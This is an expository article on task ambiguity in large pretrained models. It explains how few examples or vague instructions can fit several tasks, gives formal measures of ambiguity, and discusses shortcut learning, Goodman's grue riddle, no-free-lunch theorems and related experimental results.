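# Task ambiguity in large pretrained models: when a few examples do not settle which task was meant

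## How a pretrained model is given a task

Task ambiguity arises when the examples or instructions given to a machine learning model fit more than one task, so the model may carry out a task its user did not mean. Any system that learns from examples can run into this problem. Large pretrained models, the kind behind today's chatbots and coding agents, are especially exposed because people direct them with only a sentence or two, or a handful of examples, which was not enough for earlier models.

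Suppose a company wants a program that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. The older method was to collect thousands of reviews, pay people to label them, and train a model on the labelled reviews. A model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the function's outputs match the labels. A model trained from scratch starts with random weights, so it has to learn everything from the labelled reviews, including how English sentences are put together and that "unwatchable" is an insult. For the next task, such as sorting questions by topic, training starts again from random weights.

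### Pretraining

With pretraining, a model has much less to learn from labels. Developers first hide parts of a large body of ordinary text and adjust the model's weights until it predicts the hidden parts well. Researchers call this method self-supervised because the text provides the right answers, so nobody has to label anything.

Developers hide different parts of the text for different models. *BERT* (2018) introduced a model that fills in missing words using the words on both sides. According to *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025), the model was trained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, with 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) masked at random. Other models predict what comes next using only the text so far. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented a model of this type, OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights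 and was trained on 300 billion tokens, most of them from web pages.

Learning to guess words is useful because good guesses depend on much more than vocabulary. To predict the missing word in "I walked out after an hour; a truly ___ film", it helps to detect that the reviewer disliked the film, which is most of what a program that sorts reviews needs to do. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, argued for text prediction as a general starting point because it captures grammatical structure, links between distant words, and sentiment, and because training data is nearly unlimited. Brown and colleagues added that ordinary text sometimes contains the same small task several times in a row, as in a page of sums or a bilingual word list. To continue such a passage correctly, a model has to infer the task from the earlier entries.

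The pretrained model can do many things, but its training rewarded only continuing text plausibly, and a text can usually continue in several plausible ways. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the opening sentence of a news story, hoping it would write the rest. Nothing in the sentence ruled out its being a tweet, and the model often treated it as one and produced replies.

In the LAMBADA test, a model must supply the last word of a passage. Nothing tells a plain language model that exactly one word should follow, so it also gives probability to longer continuations, many of them good English. GPT-3 got 76.2% right with no examples. When Brown and colleagues recast the test as fill-in-the-blank and put several solved cases before each question, accuracy rose to 86.4%. With one solved case it was 72.5%, worse than with none. The researchers suggested that models need several examples before they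 recognise the pattern.

### Fine-tuning, examples and instructions

There are three main ways to tell a pretrained model which task is wanted.

Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further, this time on labelled examples of the desired behaviour, which changes its weights. The developer often also adds a small output layer, with one output for "favourable" and one for "unfavourable", and leaves the rest of the design unchanged. The resulting model specialises in that one task.

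The other two methods leave the weights as they are and work entirely through the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. A user can put solved examples there. One of the puzzles that Brown and colleagues set GPT-3 was to recover a word after someone had inserted stray characters between its letters. A short prompt of that kind looks like this:

```
s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n = succession
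r e!c.i p r o.c a/l = reciprocal
d.e f/e!a t =
```

A model that has picked up the pattern continues with "defeat". Researchers call this in-context learning, or "few-shot" learning when the prompt contains more than one example. "Learning" may be slightly too strong a word, because Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a task afresh from the prompt or recognises one it encountered during pretraining.

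Or the user can describe the task in words and give no examples at all, which researchers call "zero-shot":

```
Please unscramble the letters into a word, and write that word:
d.e f/e!a t =
```

With only the instruction, GPT-3 solved about 8% of these puzzles. With one solved example it solved 45%, and with a hundred, 67%. Some of that gap must reflect how weakly GPT-3 responded to instructions, but the instruction was also vague. Brown and colleagues used the same sentence for five kinds of puzzle, including anagrams and words spelled backwards, so only the examples showed how the letters had been changed.

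In practice, people often first try the methods that take the least work. OpenAI has advised developers to start with an instruction alone, add a couple of examples if that fails, and fine-tune only if the examples fail too.

Models now follow instructions much better than GPT-3 did, in large part because developers have added another stage of training after pretraining. A model that has only been pretrained continues text, and it may well follow a question with another question because lists of questions are common in its training text. In the added stage, called human feedback training, people write good responses to sample requests or rate the model's responses, and developers then adjust the weights to make the favoured kind of response more likely.

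*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarises a workshop about GPT-3 held in October 2020, the year the model appeared. It lists human feedback among many possible remedies for biased output, and records the objection that somebody has to choose the people who give the feedback. That choice matters for ambiguity as well as for bias. Human feedback training teaches a model a general habit of following prompts. Where a prompt could mean two things, the training may also teach the model to read it the way the raters, who have never met the user, read such prompts.

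### From thousands of labels to none

The datasets used for text classification in 2018 show roughly how much labelling the older method took. Of the six that Howard and Ruder used, the smallest, a set of questions sorted into six types, had 5,500 labelled examples. A set of film reviews had 25,000, and the largest, a set of restaurant and business reviews, had 650,000.

Howard and Ruder showed how far pretraining could reduce the number of labelled examples needed. They pretrained a model on about 28,600 Wikipedia articles and fine-tuned it on the film reviews. With 100 labelled reviews, it matched a model trained from scratch on ten times as many. When they also trained it to predict the text of 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched one trained from scratch on a hundred times as many. According to Howard and Ruder, a 2015 method for fine-tuning language models still overfitted with 10,000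 labelled examples, fitting them closely but doing poorly on new ones.

GPT-3 then made fine-tuning unnecessary for many tasks. Brown and colleagues tested it on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, with 32 examples of the task in each prompt. It scored 71.8, while a large BERT model fine-tuned on the collection's training set of about 125,000 examples scored 69.0. On some tasks, GPT-3 needed no examples. In one trivia test, it answered 64.3% of the questions correctly from the question alone and 71.2% with examples.

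This reduced the number of labels needed for a usable result, though the best results still took far more. The leading fine-tuned system at the time scored 89.0 on SuperGLUE, well above GPT-3, and on one of the eight tasks (deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences) GPT-3 did no better than chance. Brown and colleagues wrote in 2020 that fine-tuning still typically needed thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. But the change made a big difference to someone who wanted a model to correct grammar or critique a short story and had no labelled dataset for either.

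Brown and colleagues saw another advantage in prompting besides saving labour. A large model trained on a narrow dataset can learn accidental regularities in the data, and they argued that a model that only reads a few examples in its prompt has less opportunity to do so. They seem right about the effect of extra training on the weights. But a short prompt also rules out fewer interpretations of the task, which increases the risk that the model follows an accidental regularity in the examples.

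By 2026, people mostly gave models tasks by describing them (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, 2026). Of 2,163 prompt templates collected from open-source software in early 2024, 86.7% stated the task and only 19.9% included examples (Mao, He and Chen, *From Prompts to Templates*, 2025). The descriptions can be long. In a collection of mostly leaked system prompts, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of the user's words, those for chat assistants averaged 5,630 words (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, *Configuration, Not Conscience*, 2026). People still use examples, but advice about them is mixed. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) warns that examples of tool use narrow what the newest models will try, while its *Prompting best practices* still recommends a few examples, varied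 enough that the model "doesn't pick up unintended patterns".

### The blue square

*Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen et al., 2022) illustrates task ambiguity with coloured shapes. Suppose someone trains a classifier only on pictures of red squares labelled A and blue circles labelled B. If the classifier is then given a blue square, the training examples don't settle whether it should be labelled A for its shape or B for its colour.

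The right answer is A if the person who wrote the labels was sorting by shape, and B if they were sorting by colour. Both rules fit every training example, so the examples give no reason to prefer either. A thousand more red squares and blue circles would not help, but one labelled blue square would decide between the two rules.

The classifier still produces an output for a blue square, in the same form as its output for a red one. That output may be what the person wanted. The program reports no error, and the classifier would score perfectly on a test made up of more red squares and blue circles whether it had learned to sort by color or by shape.

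The ambiguity in the toy example of coloured shapes is also easy to find in ordinary data. Tamkin and colleagues point out that an object classifier may struggle with a camel in the Arctic if its training pictures do not make clear whether the label refers to the animal or its usual surroundings. Written requests can also leave a task unclear. Brown and colleagues give the example of a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash, where even a person might not know what to include or how to lay it out.

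In all these cases the specification, meaning everything the model receives to convey the task, leaves the answer to some inputs undetermined. The labels fit both rules equally well, so they cannot determine the answer for the blue square. The answer then depends on whatever tendency the model has from its design, its pretraining and any human feedback training, and on any further information the user can be prompted to give.

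## What task ambiguity is, and what it is not

A task is a rule that gives the right output for every input, including inputs the model has not seen. For open-ended work such as writing a poem, the rule gives a set of acceptable outputs. Sorting by shape and sorting by colour are both tasks. A collection of labelled pictures is only a specification, because it does not give an output for a new picture.

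Let S be the specification and T the set of tasks under consideration. The candidate tasks are the members of T that fit everything in S:

```
C(S) = { t in T : t fits S }
```

Let X be the set of inputs that matter. S is ambiguous if two candidate tasks disagree on at least one of them:

```
t1(x) ≠ t2(x)   for some t1, t2 in C(S) and some x in X
```

For the coloured shapes, the two candidates look like this:

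| | Red square | Blue circle | Blue square | Red circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label in S | A | B | none | none |
| Sort by shape | A | B | A | B |
| Sort by colour | A | B | B | A |

Labelling either of the last two pictures would rule out one of the candidates, which makes it a disambiguating example.

Whether a set of examples is ambiguous depends on which tasks we choose to include in T. If T contained every conceivable rule, any set of examples that left some input unlabelled would be ambiguous. For example, "Sort by shape, but call anything green B" fits all the labels above, but nobody would mean that, so people leave it out of T without noticing. In practice, T is the set of tasks that a person might plausibly have had in mind.

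Lists of numbers give an equally small example. The pairs [2, 5] → 2 and [4, 3] → 4 fit both "pick the first number" and "pick the even number". *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment in which the intended task was to pick the even number. Given ambiguous pairs like these, a language model got 0% of the answers right. Given pairs that ruled out the first-number reading, such as [3, 4] → 4, it got 94%. The 0% reflects only the intended task, since a model that always picked the first number would have followed every example in the ambiguous prompt.

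Finn, Xu and Levine (2018) described the problem in *Probabilistic Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, which studied models that practise on many related tasks so that they need only a few examples to learn a new one. This practice gives the model a prior, the probability it assigns to each task before it sees the specification. The paper pointed out that even with the best possible prior, a few examples may not contain enough information to settle the task, and it introduced a method that proposes several classifiers instead of one. Tamkin and colleagues extended the problem to pretrained models in the paper with the blue square, where task ambiguity means that the training data do not determine the intended behaviour on every possible input. Later the same year, *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) applied the term to written instructions as well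 as examples.

### Degrees of ambiguity

A yes-or-no definition is crude. It gives the same verdict whether users split evenly between two tasks or 999 in 1,000 of them mean the same one. The graded version puts a probability on each task given the specification, using Bayes' rule:

```
p(t | S)  is proportional to  p(S | t) × p(t)
```

Here p(t) is the prior probability of task t, and p(S | t) is the probability that a person with task t in mind would give specification S. The more widely the resulting probabilities spread over tasks, the more ambiguous S is.

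There are several ways to put a number on that spread. Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, use one minus the probability of the likeliest task:

```
A(S) = 1 − max p(t | S)
```

A is 0.1 if nine in ten people who would give the coloured shapes as examples are sorting by shape, and 0.5 if they split evenly. Jiao and colleagues give the example of the prompt "Albert Einstein was", which could continue with "German", "a physicist" or "wise". Adding a few entries before it that pair scientists with their professions makes "physicist" far more likely than the others.

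Another measure is entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. Suppose one specification leaves two tasks at 0.5 each, while another leaves one task at 0.5 and five more at 0.1 each. Both have A = 0.5, but their entropies (in natural logarithms) are 0.69 and 1.50 respectively. A is enough to tell how often the best guess will be wrong, while entropy is useful for planning how much more to ask the user. Jiao and colleagues prove that A is never more than 1 − exp(−H), so low entropy guarantees a low A.

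They also prove that a model's output probabilities differ from those of the most likely task by at most A, plus an error term for imperfect pretraining. This guarantee concerns the most likely task, which may not be the one the user meant. If one person in a hundred means something unusual by a prompt and everyone else means the usual thing, A is 0.01, but that person still gets the wrong output. Jiao and colleagues then show that examples reduce the error, but they assume that the intended task is the most likely one given each example, so this result doesn't cover that person's case.

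One of their propositions, that adding tasks to the set under consideration can never raise A, holds only if the original tasks keep their probabilities as the set grows. In that case, the probabilities over the smaller set did not sum to one. If they do sum to one, A can rise. For example, A is 0 when sorting by shape is the only task under consideration, and adding an equally probable second task raises it to 0.5.

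Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, define ambiguity without probabilities. They divide a request into requirements, which every solution must meet, and context, which only makes some solutions more likely to be wanted. H is the set of solutions that meet the requirements (not the entropy above), and H\* is the set that would really satisfy the user. The request is ambiguous if H contains all of H\* and something else besides:

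```
S is ambiguous if H ⊃ H*   (H* is strictly smaller than H)
```

The two definitions can give different results for the same request. Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts a list of names and wants it sorted by surname, as nearly everyone who makes that request does. By Jiao and colleagues' measure, the request is hardly ambiguous. By Kobalczyk and colleagues' definition, it is ambiguous, because a program that sorts by first name meets the stated requirement but the user would reject it. If a second user makes the same request but would accept either order, H and H\* coincide, and the request is not ambiguous by Kobalczyk and colleagues' definition.

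Whether H\* belongs in the definition depends on what the definition is for. Including H\* captures what can go wrong for a particular user. But a model can't see H\* when it decides whether to ask a question, so for that purpose it seems better to define ambiguity from the request and the plausible tasks alone, as the candidate definition does.

Kobalczyk and colleagues also separate ambiguity from a model's uncertainty, and this distinction seems right however ambiguity is defined. A model may give scattered answers to a clear problem because the problem is hard. It may also give consistent answers when the task is ambiguous. For example, a model with a strong tendency to sort by shape would label every blue square A, even if the labels it learned from were ambiguous.

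### Neighbouring problems

Several other problems can produce the same symptom, a wrong or unpredictable answer, but they need different remedies.

**An ambiguous input to a clear task.** In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin and colleagues give the example of working out whom "her" refers to in "the nurse handed the doctor her phone". A reader can understand this task and still be unable to do it, because the sentence does not contain the answer. With the blue square, the reader can see everything about the input but does not know what to do with it. Asking users what they want helps with the square, but working out whose phone it is requires more information about the nurse and the doctor.

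**Noisy labels.** Suppose the person sorting by shape misclicks and labels one red square B. Then no rule that treats all red squares alike fits S, and C(S) may be empty. So "fits" has to allow for a few mistakes, which the graded version does through p(S | t). If labellers err independently 5% of the time and the two tasks are equally probable at first, one blue square labelled A raises the probability of sorting by shape to 95%, and a second raises it to 99.7%. More labels of the same kind reduce the effect of noise, but no number of red squares will show whether the person is sorting by shape or by colour.

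A formula can be clear and still state the wrong task. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models translate programming exercises into logical formulas that software can check code against. One exercise asks for the largest position in a list at which a number is smaller than the number before it, or −1 if there is no such position. In 30 attempts, a model produced the correct formula five times. Eight times it produced a formula that also accepts −1 when such a position exists. For the list [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], the faulty formula accepts both −1 and the right answer, which is 1 (counting from zero).

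The faulty formula is unambiguous because it determines exactly which answers pass for every list, but it does so incorrectly. The intended task is not among the candidates, so a question designed to choose between them would never reveal it. Somebody has to compare the formula with what the exercise was meant to require.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, which is data similar to the training data but set aside for testing. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. The copies all scored about 75.9% on ordinary test pictures, but their scores varied much more on pixelated ones.

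Nobody doubts what label a pixelated dog should get, so the task was clear to the people involved, but different training runs produced different models. Conversely, a pipeline that produced a colour sorter on every run would not be underspecified in this sense, although its training data of red squares and blue circles would still be ambiguous. The two notions overlap if the training data count as the whole specification. The pixelated dog is then like a blue square, because rules that fit the data disagree on how to label it.

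Terms vary between papers, which makes the literature harder to follow. Kobalczyk and colleagues use "task underspecification" for what they formally define as task ambiguity. *LHAW* (2026), which tests AI agents on long tasks, reserves "underspecification" for requests that lack information the agent cannot do without, and uses "semantic ambiguity" for requests with several valid readings. *AM-Bench* (2026), another test of agents, uses "underspecification" for both and calls them "missingness" and "ambiguity". Under the candidate definition, a missing detail is one source of ambiguity. For example, "send the contract to the client" fits three tasks if the user has three clients. Separating missing information from multiple readings is still useful in practice, because an agent can sometimes guess well between readings but cannot guess an address it has never seen.

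### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under changed conditions. In their simplest demonstration, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the positions changed, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify objects by their position instead of their shape.

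At least three rules fit the training pictures: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. An ordinary test set could not distinguish these rules because it repeated the arrangement of the training set. A star in a moon's position is a disambiguating example because it could distinguish them. Tamkin and colleagues therefore describe shortcut learning as one form of task ambiguity.

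Shortcut learning is a special case of task ambiguity because it also requires the learner to adopt a candidate task other than the intended one. The stars and moons were ambiguous before training began, and they would have stayed ambiguous if the network had happened to learn shape. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, a common design for image recognition, could not have taken this particular shortcut. Changing the network's design changes its behaviour without making the specification any less ambiguous.

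Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training pictures could have shown the network which rule they intended, so calling the result a shortcut can wrongly suggest that the network was lazy. Animals also learn unintended rules. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, despite their poor colour vision, but were actually smelling the paint.

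Many real shortcuts fit the definition only loosely. One classifier for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital an image came from, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and based its prediction on that hospital's pneumonia rate. This works reasonably well but gets some labels wrong, because a hospital with many pneumonia patients also X-rays people without it. A rule that detected the disease itself would presumably have fitted the training labels better. Such cases count as task ambiguity only if a rule can "fit" the examples despite some errors, which the definition must already allow when labels are noisy.

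### Candidates that differ only on inputs that never occur

Suppose the labelled shapes come from a factory that makes only red squares and blue circles. Sorting by shape and sorting by colour are different rules that both fit the examples, and they give the same result for everything the factory makes. If X contains only red squares and blue circles, the specification is not ambiguous.

A(S) can still be 0.5 here, because it measures doubt about the rule and takes no account of what the doubt will cost. A measure of the cost has to weight each input by how often it turns up:

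```
expected error = Σ p(x) × (1 − max p(y | x, S))
```

In this formula, p(y | x, S) is the total probability of the tasks that give output y on input x. If 1% of parts are blue squares, none are red circles, and the two rules are equally probable, the best guess will be wrong on 0.5% of parts. In the factory with no blue squares, it will be wrong on none.

For such a factory, it makes no practical difference which rule the owner intended, because any rule that agrees with the intended one on the inputs that will occur is good enough. But X is a forecast of those inputs. If the factory starts making blue squares next year, the same labels become ambiguous.

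People can also easily mistake a rare input for an impossible one. Two readings of a request for a program that processes names might differ only on an empty name. A programmer might never think to test that case, but it can occur when someone submits a blank form.

### A user who has not decided

The case is harder when someone labelled red squares and blue circles because those were the pictures available, and never thought about blue squares. The specification is still ambiguous. But if an intended task must be a rule that covers every input, there may not be one, because the person had no intention about blue squares.

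Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *How Systems Treat Intent*, offer a useful way to divide such cases, based on a review of 198 papers about interactive AI systems. They draw on the philosopher Michael Bratman's point that people can commit to an end without settling every detail of how to reach it. A detail is "underexpressed" if the user has an answer in mind but has not conveyed it. It is "underconstrained" if any reasonable choice would do. It is "indeterminate" if the user has no answer yet but would accept some options and reject others on seeing them.

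In the blue square example, the intention is underexpressed if the person is sorting by shape but has not said so, which is the ordinary case. If the detail is underconstrained, the intended task accepts both A and B for a blue square, so either answer is correct. The intended task is incomplete only in the indeterminate case, where there is not yet any fact about whether A is a mistake.

People do seem to be in that position fairly often. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) found that grading language model outputs changed people's grading criteria. Participants needed criteria to grade, but had to grade before they could say what their criteria were. In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a user who wants a personal essay with a "unique tone" but cannot say what kind. Asking "what type of unique tone do you want?" does not help, because the user has no answer yet.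 The user works it out only after rejecting one draft as too emotional and another as too distant.

The candidate definition still works in this case because it does not mention the intended task. The case is harder for definitions that rely on a fixed set of acceptable solutions, as H\* does, and for any test that marks answers against what the user meant.

A clarifying question can shape what a user wants as well as reveal it. Kim and colleagues distinguish users who discover a preference they were already disposed towards from users who construct one during the conversation, but they model only discovery. They acknowledge that construction would give the assistant more influence over the user's preferences. For example, someone who sees a blue square next to a red square may decide that shape is what counts, but might have chosen colour if the blue square had been next to a blue circle.

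## Why fewer examples leave more tasks open

Each label gives limited information about which task was meant. Suppose the only labels are A and B. The remaining candidate tasks divide into those that give A for a new input and those that give B, and the input's label eliminates one of the two groups. Since n labels can come out in at most 2^n ways, they can distinguish at most 2^n tasks. In information theory, this means each label carries at most one bit.

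Sixteen yes-or-no labels can tell apart at most 2^16 = 65,536 tasks. The number of possible tasks grows extremely fast as features are added. With three yes-or-no features, such as shape, colour and size, there are eight kinds of input and 2^8 = 256 ways to label them. With five features, there are 32 kinds of input and about 4.3 billion ways to label them. Labels for sixteen of those kinds would still leave 65,536 tasks open, one for each way of labelling the other sixteen.

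Nobody would ever mean most of these tasks. If only 1,000 are plausible, ten labels could in principle be enough to identify the intended one. But a label provides a full bit of information only when half the remaining candidate tasks give the label A and half give B. If all of them give A, the label A rules none of them out, which is why another thousand red squares don't help.

Longer outputs can carry more information. An answer that could be any of 1,000 equally likely words carries about ten bits. This may partly explain why a single solved word puzzle helped GPT-3 so much.

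### Two features that nearly always agree

People often take examples as they come instead of choosing ones that distinguish between the candidate tasks. Suppose a company wants to pick out messages from angry customers, and most angry customers ask for a refund. If "the writer is angry" and "the writer wants a refund" agree on 95% of messages, only the other 5%, such as a polite refund request or a furious complaint about a rude employee, are disambiguating examples.

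The chance that n randomly chosen messages include none of them is 0.95^n:

| Random examples | Chance that none is disambiguating |
|---|---|
| 4 | 81% |
| 16 | 44% |
| 32 | 19% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

Examples can distinguish two rules only if they include an input on which the rules disagree. If the rules disagree on one message in twenty, it takes 90 randomly chosen examples to have a 99% chance of including at least one such message. If they disagree on one in a hundred, it takes 459, and if they disagree on one in a thousand, it takes 4,603. In general, when the rules disagree on a small share d of inputs, the number needed is roughly 4.6/d.

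The number of rival tasks matters much less than how often they disagree with the intended one. Suppose each of 1,000 rivals disagrees with the intended task on at least 5% of messages. The chance that a given rival fits all n random examples is at most 0.95^n, so the chance that any rival does is at most 1,000 × 0.95^n, which falls below 1% at 225 examples. With 1,000,000 rivals, the bound falls below 1% at 360 examples.

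Someone who has thought of the refund rule can do far better by labelling one polite refund request. But a person who has never noticed that anger and refunds go together has no reason to look for messages that have one without the other.

A model that learns the refund rule will still be right about 95% of messages, but only while the mix of messages stays the same.

If the features always agree, no number of examples is enough to settle which one the task depends on. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) makes this point about language models' training text. If two words always occur together in the same order, the text gives no basis for deciding whether only one of them matters to what follows or both do.

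Philosophers encountered this difficulty well before machine learning existed. In 1928 Rudolf Carnap tried to recover qualities such as colours using only a record of which experiences partly resemble which others, by grouping experiences that all resemble one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* illustrates the method with striped bars. The method recovers green, black and red correctly if at least one bar has green without black, but it misses green if every bar with green also has black. Goodman, an American philosopher, called this problem the "constant companionship difficulty".

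The variety of the examples matters as well as their number. If every angry customer in the examples wants a refund and no calm customer does, even a hundred messages won't show whether the task is to detect anger or refund requests. Five messages may be enough if one of them is a polite refund request.

### When both tasks fit equally well

To compare two of the tasks that remain, it is easiest to write Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

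```
posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio
```

The prior odds are the ratio of the two tasks' prior probabilities. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the examples are under the first task as under the second.

Take a learner that starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of sorting by shape over sorting by colour. Both tasks give a red square the label A, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 1, after one red square or a thousand. The prior alone decides how the learner labels a blue square. (The choice of inputs can itself be evidence if people pick examples with a task in mind, an idea known as the size principle.)

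A blue square labelled B does change the odds. If labellers make mistakes 5% of the time, that label is 19 times as probable if the task is to sort by colour. The odds become 3 to 19, so sorting by colour now has a probability of 86%.

A strong prior can outweigh a few such examples. If the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of shape, shape is still more probable than colour after two blue squares labelled B, at 73%. After a third, colour is more probable, at 87%. Until then, the learner does better to treat the unexpected labels as labelling errors.

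In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) show a language model overcoming a misleading cue in roughly this way. They gave one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models up to 50 solved sums in which a multiplication sign replaced the plus sign. The model's confidence in the correct digits of a new sum started low and recovered as the examples accumulated. When the sign varied among multiplication, division and subtraction across the examples, confidence stayed low and erratic. Their explanation is that one consistent wrong sign counts against addition only once, while the evidence for addition keeps growing. If each example has a new wrong sign, the evidence against addition keeps growing too.

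Jiao and colleagues prove a related condition for prompts made of examples. In their upper bound on the error, each example multiplies the remaining ambiguity by roughly c × ε, where c is the largest ratio between the prior probabilities of any two tasks and ε reflects how ambiguous the least clear example is on its own. The ambiguity shrinks exponentially if ε is below 1/c. But an example that leaves two tasks equally probable has an ε of at least 1, so the bound never shrinks with such examples. The condition is stricter than Bayes' rule requires, because the bound applies the prior ratio c again for every example.

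### Why the examples never settle it alone

Goodman's "new riddle of induction" is an argument that the prior is necessary no matter how large and varied the set of examples is.

Suppose every emerald examined so far is green. A thing is "grue" if it is examined before some future time t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is then grue as well as green, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But for an emerald first examined after t, the first rule predicts green and the second predicts blue.

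Suppose "grue" describes things that are green if first observed before time t and blue otherwise. Examples observed before t cannot distinguish the task of identifying green things from the task of identifying grue things, because both fit every example. An example after t can distinguish them, but there will be other words like "grue" with later dates. For any finite set of examples, someone can define a rule that fits all of them but gives a different answer from the expected rule on the next input.

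Whether "green" or "grue" counts as the simpler rule depends on the language one starts from. "Grue" seems contrived to English speakers because its definition mentions a date. But Goodman imagined speakers whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", which applies to things examined before t if they are blue and to everything else if it is green. These speakers would have to define "green" as applying to things examined before t if they are grue and to everything else if it is bleen, so for them the definition of "green" mentions a date. The two languages are exactly symmetrical, and *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) notes that appealing to Occam's razor therefore does not solve the riddle. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) draws the same lesson for machine learning, where the choice of language is part of the learner's bias.

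Kolmogorov complexity, a mathematical measure of simplicity, limits this dependence. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. This length can differ between two general-purpose programming languages by at most the length of a program that translates between them. The translator's length is usually negligible for a million labels, but it can exceed all the information in four labels, which carry at most four bits.

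Goodman's solution was that people prefer "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that they have used it, or words that apply to the same things, in many more past predictions. This describes how people choose but doesn't show that they choose correctly. A model trained on human writing presumably learns much of the same preference.

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, express this point mathematically. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds. Someone has tasted six kinds and wants to predict whether the other two are tasty. There are four possibilities: both are, neither is, only the first is, or only the second is. Whatever a learner predicts, it is completely right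 in one of the four cases, half right in two and completely wrong in one. Its average accuracy across the four cases is therefore 50%, even if it always predicts the opposite of what the pattern in its examples suggests.

This average treats all four possibilities as equally likely, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that Wolpert never justified doing so. If every labelling of the unseen cases is equally likely, past examples carry no information about new ones, so no learner can beat another on average. Without making that assumption, Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend the weaker claim that any learner working from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well.

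The usual reply is that real learners have priors that suit the world. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives the most concrete version of this reply. Almost no random data can be compressed. At most one random bit string in 512 has a description ten or more bits shorter than itself. Real datasets, including their labels, compress well, and neural networks seem to favour the same kind of regularity. When the researchers rearranged tables about airline delays and advertising clicks into pictures, networks designed for photographs still learned to predict the labels. GPT-3 gave much higher probability to number sequences that short formulas generate, and even language models with random weights tended to favour such sequences.

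This is a good answer to the claim that machine learning cannot work. Even on this answer, though, the examples alone don't determine the task, which is the point that matters for task ambiguity. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that every learner that works from data alone must have a bias. Past success isn't a neutral reason to trust a particular bias either, since expecting the success to continue is itself an induction. The practical conclusion in *Solomonoff induction* (2026) is that people should try to understand which assumptions their methods rely on.

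A preference for simple rules also helps with only some ambiguities. It gives a learner a reason to prefer green to grue, at least in a language like English. But shape and colour are both simple, and so are anger and refunds. In the pictures of stars and moons, position was presumably at least as simple as shape, and the network learned position. A preference for simple rules generally suits a regular world, but it doesn't determine which of several simple rules a particular person had in mind.

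Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard learning methods take as input both data and a set of rules that the user considers suitable. The mathematical guarantees for these methods are relative to the best rule in that set. Someone who pastes four examples into a prompt rarely supplies such a set, so the model has to rely on the one it acquired in training, unless the user narrows that set in words.

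### The same number of examples, chosen differently

Tong and colleagues tested how much the choice of examples matters when the number of examples is fixed. Their theory predicts that error falls roughly as e^(−αN), where N is the number of examples and α is how much evidence an average example provides against the competing task that is hardest to rule out. In the prompt "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris, USA → ?", Tokyo and Paris are both the capital and the largest city, so α is close to zero for these two rules, and the answer could be Washington or New York. "Australia → Sydney, Turkey → Istanbul" also has two examples, but it rules out the capital rule because neither city is a capital.

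The experiment used one task that matched countries to sports and another that matched companies to people, such as their founders. Each task had ten ambiguous pairs, which fitted several plausible rules, and ten identifying pairs, which pointed more strongly to one rule. For example, a country matched to its distinctive traditional sport was an identifying pair. Each prompt contained two, four or eight pairs of one kind, and the test questions were the same for both kinds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with ambiguous pairs, then with identifying pairs.

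| Task and model | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports, smaller Qwen3 | 12.2 / 17.6 | 15.1 / 41.0 | 16.4 / 55.9 |
| Sports, larger Qwen3 | 26.5 / 42.1 | 26.7 / 54.2 | 20.2 / 60.2 |
| People, smaller Qwen3 | 73.5 / 90.8 | 77.5 / 95.0 | 82.0 / 99.0 |
| People, larger Qwen3 | 71.3 / 94.0 | 70.8 / 93.1 | 64.8 / 84.5 |

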